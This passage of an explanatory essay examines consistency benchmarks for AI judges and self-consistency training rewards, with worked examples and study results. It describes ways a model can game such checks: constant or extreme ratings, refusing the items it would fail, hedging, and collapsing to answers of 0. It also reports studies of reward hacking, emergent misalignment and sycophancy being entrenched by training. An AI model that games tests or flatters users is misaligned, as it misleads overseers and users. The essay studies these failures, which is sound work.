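| Ordinary | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Compressed | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Extreme | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

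The compressed judge makes the same distinctions as the ordinary one on a scale a tenth as wide. The division gives the two judges the same score, whereas without it the compressed judge would look a hundred times more consistent. The constant judge's ratio is zero divided by zero, so it no longer gets a perfect score, but the grader needs a separate rule to score it.

The extreme judge illustrates a new exploit that Oesterheld noticed himself. Giving many ratings of 0 and 1 increases the variance and may make it easier to stay consistent. In the table, the extreme judge rounds the ordinary judge's ratings, and its ratio falls from 0.2 to 0. But rounding is risky near the middle of the scale. If one of the four rewrites crossed from 0 to 1, the ratio would rise to 1, which is worse than the ordinary judge's. A safer trick is to base extreme ratings on a feature that stays the same when a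 critique is reworded. A judge that gave 1 to every critique of an ethical argument and 0 to every other critique would have a ratio of 0 without evaluating anything.

Oesterheld's measure also corrects for random variation in the ratings. Suppose a model's ratings of a critique and its rewrite have the same true average and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 ratings of each, the two sample averages will still differ, and the squared difference will be 0.004 on average. Oesterheld subtracts an estimate of this amount so that he doesn't mistake random variation for a response to the wording.

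### ACCoRD and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the same research group published a larger test in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The index combines three benchmarks into one score. ACCoRD, which measures consistency, makes up 20% of the score, LMCA makes up 60%, and multiple-choice questions about decision theory make up the other 20%.

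ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, written by language models and filtered automatically. Each concerns probabilities or preference orderings. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A. The researchers checked and approved 567 of the constraints, about 4%, and only those count towards the index.

Human checking matters because a plausible constraint can be wrong. For example, the total view implies the repugnant conclusion, so nobody should be more confident in the total view than in the conclusion. A model that reversed this constraint would penalize everyone who accepts the conclusion for other reasons. But checking takes time, which reduces the advantage of automation. Rating a short critique for LMCA takes 5 to 15 minutes, so the 2,140 ratings now in that dataset took roughly 180 to 535 hours of expert work.

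The announcement doesn't explain how ACCoRD scores a model that gives every claim the same probability. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency, and constant answers are much more consistent than random ones, so such a model could score well. But because of how the index is weighted, even a full score on ACCoRD would add only 20 points, while the highest-scoring model in August, Claude Opus 5, had 73.6. Constant ratings would get no points on LMCA, because the index scores that part by the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', as the research group Epoch AI explains. Human ratings are noisy, so the researchers expect a perfect judge to score about 85 on LMCA, which limits the whole index to about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

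The announcement also doesn't give a general rule for refusals. GPT-4 refused to answer 18% of the ACCoRD items fully, and Cooper and colleagues describe its score as based on incomplete data, which suggests that they left those items out. Leaving out refusals could reward a model for refusing the questions it would have answered inconsistently, though there is no sign that GPT-4 did this. For example, if a model would violate 113 of the 567 constraints (20%) but refused 102 of the items it would have failed, its violation rate would fall to 11 out of 465 (2.4%).

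When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the researchers used Opus 5's answer. This fills in the missing answer, but the score then partly reflects Opus 5, and a constraint may compare answers from two models. Andrews and Sarkar instead repeated a question whenever a model refused it. A third option is to give no credit for a missing answer. The training reward in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) has a term that is 0 when the answer is empty.

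### Who chooses the questions

Whether automation makes hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting easier depends largely on who chooses the claims that the checker examines. If the system under test chooses them, automation helps it cheat, because it can try thousands of small edits, keep whichever one removes the inconsistency, and never be tested on the question that would have exposed the edit. A human author who reread the essay after each change might at least be embarrassed by the repeated qualifications.

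If the checker chooses the questions and requires an answer to each, the respondent can't stay silent. For example, it could require a strict preference between every pair of worlds on a list. The table gives the chance that random answers would satisfy transitivity.

| Worlds | Questions | Chance that random answers are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% |
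| 10 | 45 | About 1 in 10 million |

Software can also produce such questions in any quantity. *LogiConBench* generates graphs of logically connected statements and turns them into ordinary English, with a known answer for each. On the harder of its two tasks, the best of 14 leading models got only 34% of the items exactly right.

How questions connect matters more than how many there are. In the stock market study, questions about two stocks together, or about two days together, exposed more inconsistency than questions about each alone. This held even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed and changed only how tightly logic connected them. Random noise wasn't the main cause, because GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time when they repeated a question. In one extreme case, it put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000, of a small rise at 0.3833, and of either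 at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011.

Asking the same thing in another form can also expose inconsistencies. Dragonevskiy tested four small models on facts and invented cases, with questions in Russian and English. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 seemed almost perfectly consistent within a single format, but often wasn't across formats. The median profit from checks on negations and paraphrases was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5, for questions about which of two mountains is higher.

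But someone who follows a fixed rule can answer any number of forced questions without contradiction. Ranking worlds by total well-being satisfies transitivity for 10 worlds or 10,000, and so does ranking them alphabetically. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who is consistent whatever anyone asks. For everyone else, adding questions can only raise the measured inconsistency or leave it unchanged. A longer test therefore favours dogmatists over people trying to balance several considerations.

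Dragonevskiy's results suggest that this is a problem for language models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost completely certain of nearly all its answers, which makes many of the checks easy to pass. He recommends reporting a model's confidence alongside its consistency. High confidence is fine when a model has the information to answer, so it helps to include questions where it doesn't. SmolLM3, another model in the study, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as it should be. A philosophical checker could give only the names of two worlds and ask which is better. If a model confidently ranks them, its consistency doesn't come from reasoning about well-being.

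A checker can also make easy repairs less attractive by asking new questions after each revision. In Parfit's mere addition paradox, an author who added "in most cases" to a principle must then decide whether each new addition of people is an exception, and the revised principle doesn't settle it. An author who distinguished higher goods from comfort can work out an answer from the distinction, and may discover that the answer is wrong. An author who accepted that Z (a huge population with lives barely worth living) is better than A (a smaller population with very good lives), and adopted the total view to go with it, can answer every question by adding up wellbeing. The checker would have to ask why they believe the total view, and then someone would have to judge their argument.

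## Training models to agree with themselves

A developer can also use a consistency check as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A self-consistency reward scores answers by how well they agree with the model's other answers, without reference to a correct answer. This is attractive in philosophy, where nobody has the correct answers, but training favours anything that raises the score, including hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting.

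### Paying for the most common answer

The simplest method is the majority-vote reward. The model answers the same question several times, often 16. Each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the matching answers more likely.

Suppose a model is asked which of the four claims about population ethics is false, and its answer varies from one try to the next, with starting frequencies equal to the probabilities derived from Grilo's survey. In a simplified form of the training, each round multiplies each answer's frequency by the chance that another try would give the same answer, then rescales the frequencies to sum to 100%.

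| Claim the model calls false | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repugnant conclusion is false | 56% | 77.9% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Benign addition | 25% | 15.5% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Non-anti-egalitarianism | 16% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Transitivity | 3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After three rounds, the model bites the bullet and accepts the repugnant conclusion almost every time, although it started with only a slight tendency to do so and has been given no new argument. If it had started by rejecting benign addition most often, the same rule would have made it reject benign addition almost every time.

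Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a similar result for a reward based on the majority vote itself. Training to maximize this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up earning full reward for it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for one question at a time, but they also point out that a model can agree with itself on all questions at once by writing "0" for every maths problem. Contrast-consistent search needed a confidence term to rule out the same kind of degenerate solution, which was to answer 0.5 to everything.

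### Gains followed by collapse

The reward often helps before it does harm. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training on maths at first improved a model about as much as training on correct answers. When they kept training, performance collapsed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) documents such a collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. At step 846 it could still reason correctly, and only its final answers were wrong. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 g and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again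 answered 0. The reward depended only on the final answer, and all the model's attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward.

Rahman and colleagues found that, at the outset, majority voting helped only models with extra training in maths. It began to help a small Llama model after they trained it on 43,500 maths problems with fully worked reasoning, and it helped more if the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work. Their explanation is that the worked examples taught the model to give answers that its reasoning supports.

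Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without any dramatic collapse. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Yang, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. When the model trained on answers chosen by majority vote among its own attempts, the share of attempts giving the most common answer rose much faster than when it trained on the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% and levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling. Training on the correct answers gave 62.7%, which is an upper bound because the model was tested on the same problems it trained on. Yang and colleagues then weighted the votes by the model's confidence and reduced the influence of questions on which nearly all attempts agreed, but this raised accuracy only to 23.5%.

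Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a solution, they measured which of the model's different final answers the reasoning so far made most likely. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, 82% of the steps in correct solutions already favoured the solution's final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. After training with a reward based on this pattern, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with a common method that uses correct answers. The gain was small, but the reward stayed accurate for longer.

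This reward would penalize a solution that derives 68.4 g and then answers 0, but only while some other attempt still ends in 68.4 g. Once every attempt ends in 0, the steps have no other answer to point to. Another gap matters more in philosophy. If a model always compares populations by adding up well-being, its reasoning will point to its final answer from the first line, whether or not that method is right.

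### Why majority voting often works anyway

The three-round example considers only one question, but a model uses the same internal numbers to answer every question. A training step adds up the changes computed from hundreds of questions and applies the total. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculate that less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own contribution. A wrong label on one question therefore does little damage by itself, but many wrong labels do more if they push the model in the same direction.

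Suppose the majority answer is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, and each of those pushes the model one unit towards better reasoning. The other 300 each push it one unit in some other direction. If those directions are unrelated, the 300 pushes mostly cancel, leaving a combined push of about √300, or 17 units. If they all point the same way, the combined push is 300 units.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels on purpose. They flipped some rewards at random and others by a shared rule based on the length of the answer. The table shows how well the direction of the update then matched the direction with correct labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one, and a negative value a partly opposite one. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error.)

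| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting behaved like random flipping. On all five models examined, its update matched the correct one to within the margin of error. It could even correct wrong majorities. Of 134 hard problems that the model didn't train on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps. Training on correct answers still did better in the end, raising majority-vote accuracy on a wider set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it only to 77.2%.

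Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions. Philosophy looks like such a case. If a model tends to judge outcomes by adding up well-being, and that is a mistake, the tendency will affect its answers about population size, trolley problems and animal farming in much the same way. Training on a larger and more varied set of questions would then strengthen the tendency instead of averaging it out. We can't check whether philosophical errors are shared, because the measurement compares the model's update with one based on correct answers, which we don't have for philosophy.

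### Keeping other answers in play

Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, meaning any training term that keeps a model's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out how much is needed. As in the three-round example, they consider one question at a time and reward each answer according to the chance that another attempt agrees with it. An exploration term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal frequency.

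With four possible answers, the initial favourite almost always wins if c is below 1/4. At c = 0.1, it ends up with 92% of the attempts. If c is above 1/3, all four answers end up at 25%. Between these thresholds, the result depends on the starting frequencies. For the question about population ethics, weak exploration therefore produces a model that bites the bullet and strong exploration produces one that hedges evenly, and neither result depends on any argument.

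Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority, because it never changes the order of the answers. Correcting the majority requires a signal that distinguishes between the answers, such as a verifier that rejects some of them.

They trained a small maths model on 128 problems, chosen so that its initial favourite answer was wrong on half. Among the problems where the model had not already settled on one answer, it did so within 200 steps on 66% to 79% without exploration, and on at most 2% with a bonus for rare answers to encourage exploration. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it, but a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without. When a separate model picked the best of 32 attempts, the untrained model scored 60.3%,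 higher than the two trained models' 56.9% and 52.6%.

The theoretical results all imply that training on one isolated question entrenches the answer the model already favours. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when a model trains on many questions, perhaps because their experiments repeated questions to different degrees. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 problems per step from about 29,000 and report only the first 20 steps, so hardly any problem needed to come up twice. In the experiment by Hwang and Hwang, each problem came up about 25 times. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions for more than 800 steps. Repetition gives errors time to accumulate, as Wilson and colleagues warn, although the experiments also used different models and settings.

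### Internal Coherence Maximization

A majority vote compares answers to the same question. Internal Coherence Maximization, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced, compares a model's verdicts on many different questions. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that makes this score as high as possible:

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of logical inconsistencies)

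The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. The method computes mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the others as examples, and adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. The model then trains on the labels that score best.

Logical consistency alone would allow far too many sets of labels. One rule for maths problems is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct, but labelling every answer incorrect satisfies it, as do many arbitrary sets of labels. The arbitrary labels follow no pattern, so the model can't predict one from the others unless the labels track something it already represents, such as whether a solution is correct. Adding mutual predictability therefore moves the score from consistency towards coherence, because the labels have to support one another.

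Mutual predictability has its own degenerate solution, which is to give every example the same label, since that makes the labels very easy to predict. The logical rules block this in some tasks. For example, when the model compares two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot get the same label.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at judging maths solutions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result somewhat eases the worry about shared errors, because labels that followed popular belief might also have been easy to predict. But the method could not recover a preference that the model had no reason to have learned, such as a made-up fondness for poems that mention the sun.

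In philosophy, mutual predictability favours views that follow a simple rule. Suppose a utilitarian gives verdicts on ten cases, and the model assigns each verdict a probability of 0.95 given the others. For someone who weighs several considerations, the probability is 0.70. The log probabilities sum to −0.51 for the utilitarian and −3.57 for the other person. If neither contradicts themselves, the utilitarian scores higher. A strict Kantian might score just as well, so Farquhar and colleagues' objection to contrast-consistent search applies here too.

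### Models trained to misbehave

The studies so far ask whether consistency training makes answers more accurate. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, ask what it does to a model that already behaves badly. They deliberately gave 108 open models one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. One trick was to write code that works only for the test cases.
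- Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in general.
- Reliance on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model generates its own training answers, for example by picking the answer it is most confident in or revising a draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue. Bias-augmented training teaches the model to give the same output for both prompts, and activation training teaches it to have the same internal activations.

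| Fault | Share of all runs in which it decreased | Average change, activation training | Average change, bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Consistency training therefore tended to reduce the first two faults and to increase sycophancy. It also raised the average score for complying on a separate test of harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

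Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and training keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, 87.5% of the kept answers will be sycophantic, because the only way to avoid keeping one is to draw three that aren't. If sycophantic answers always score lower, the share is 12.5%, and if the score is unrelated to sycophancy, it stays at 50%.

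This condition explained little of what happened. In most cases, scores were almost unrelated to misbehaviour. In one typical case, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across the range of scores. Training on a single answer, with no selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as picking from several. Africa and Mani therefore suspect the main cause is distribution shift. The answers a model writes for its own training differ as a group from its ordinary answers, so training on them changes the model whichever ones it keeps. They don't claim a full causal explanation.

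Sycophancy seems to be an exception. Training on one unselected answer lowered it by 0.7 points, whereas picking the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. The paper attributes this to sycophancy being a stable habit, while reward hacking is a collection of fragile tricks. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one template of validation and praise. Reward-hacking answers varied widely, and the outputs of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much as they did for sycophancy.

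This resembles bullet-biting in one respect. Pressure to be consistent removes only what varies, so a fault that appears everywhere survives, like the aim of Gibbard's coherent Caligula. But a sycophantic model doesn't hold an absurd view. It consistently agrees with users, so it may contradict itself by telling one that the answer is 14 and another that it is 7. A check that varied the user's opinion would catch the contradiction.

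The two methods that use pairs of prompts were designed for this problem, and earlier researchers had used them successfully against sycophancy. Those researchers started with ordinary models, which usually answer the plain prompt well. The models in this experiment were often sycophantic even on the plain prompt, so the training copied the fault. A bullet-biter makes a comparable choice by treating the theory as the standard and changing judgments to match it. The increase in sycophancy occurred mostly in models without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It averaged 19.8 points for the raw Llama models and about zero for the tuned ones. This is reassuring about sycophancy in finished products, but it is little evidence about other stable faults.

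### The case for consistency training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* that developers should train models for consistency much more. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it misses faults that show up only when someone compares answers. For example, a model might agree with one user who asks it to confirm that the food additive MSG is safe, and with another who asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful. Each reply may look fine to the person who rates it. Developers can catch the problem with a rule that the model's verdict must not depend on the user's opinion, and they can apply this rule without knowing whether MSG is safe.

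Pres and colleagues argue that such rules are often easier to write than correct answers. That is true of the MSG rule, but a plausible rule can still be wrong. One of their examples requires a model to give opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. "Bees are fish" and "bees are birds" contradict each other and are both false, so the rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both.

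They also warn that a model may become so cautious that its answers "trivially avoid contradiction", and suggest two remedies. One is to train for consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers. The other is to train for consistency at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training a model for both helpfulness and consistency works only if the two are weighted correctly. Suppose the total score is helpfulness plus λ times consistency, where a contradiction counts as −1. Specific answers score 0.9 for helpfulness and contradict one another 30% of the time, while evasive answers score 0.2 and never do.

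| Weight on consistency (λ) | Specific answers | Evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Evasive answers get a higher joint score once λ exceeds about 2.3. Below that, the model scores best by staying specific and reducing its contradictions if it can. In philosophy, keeping λ below that level would discourage hedging and vacuity, but not bullet-biting. The four views about population ethics are equally specific and consistent, so the joint score can separate them only if the people or models that judge helpfulness also judge the arguments.

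The penalty for moving away from the original model would heavily penalize a sudden switch to answering 0, but it also helps preserve the original model's biases, including any sycophancy.

The proposal is more moderate than its title suggests. Pres and colleagues accept that too much consistency could make models harmfully rigid, and they don't want perfectly consistent models. Stenseke and colleagues, who defend inconsistency when a model has good reasons for it, could agree with much of this. The two groups would disagree about whether a training score can separate good reasons from bad ones.

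### From mathematics to philosophy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and science, where researchers can check whether a model's answers are correct. The failures carry over to philosophy more easily than the successes.

A philosophical model could earn the same reward as one that writes 0 for every science problem by ending every answer with "it depends on the circumstances", and this would be harder to notice. It might even reason carefully towards a conclusion first, as Qwen2.5-3B did with the sugar problem. Researchers could tell that Qwen2.5-3B improved and then collapsed because they could plot its accuracy. In philosophy they would see only the reward, which stays high throughout a collapse.

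The successes depend on conditions that may not hold in philosophy. Majority voting works well when the most common answer is usually right and the exceptions are unrelated to one another. For one model that Wilson and colleagues studied, the vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of answers. Nobody can produce such a figure for questions about population ethics. Oesterheld found a weak association between consistent judging and good judging, but this doesn't help much either, because training on consistency could break it.

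Researchers could still narrow the gap by choosing checkable subjects that are more like philosophy. Probability puzzles would be a good start, because many people make the same mistakes on them. A team could hide the answers, train a model only to be consistent, and see whether the shared mistakes became rarer or more firmly fixed. Success on puzzles that most people get wrong would tell us much more about this than success on ordinary maths problems.

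A team training a model to give consistent philosophical verdicts could monitor the training indirectly by regularly testing how well the model rates unseen arguments that experts have also rated, like those in the LMCA dataset. If the model's ratings got worse, the team would have a reason to stop training even if the consistency score was still rising.
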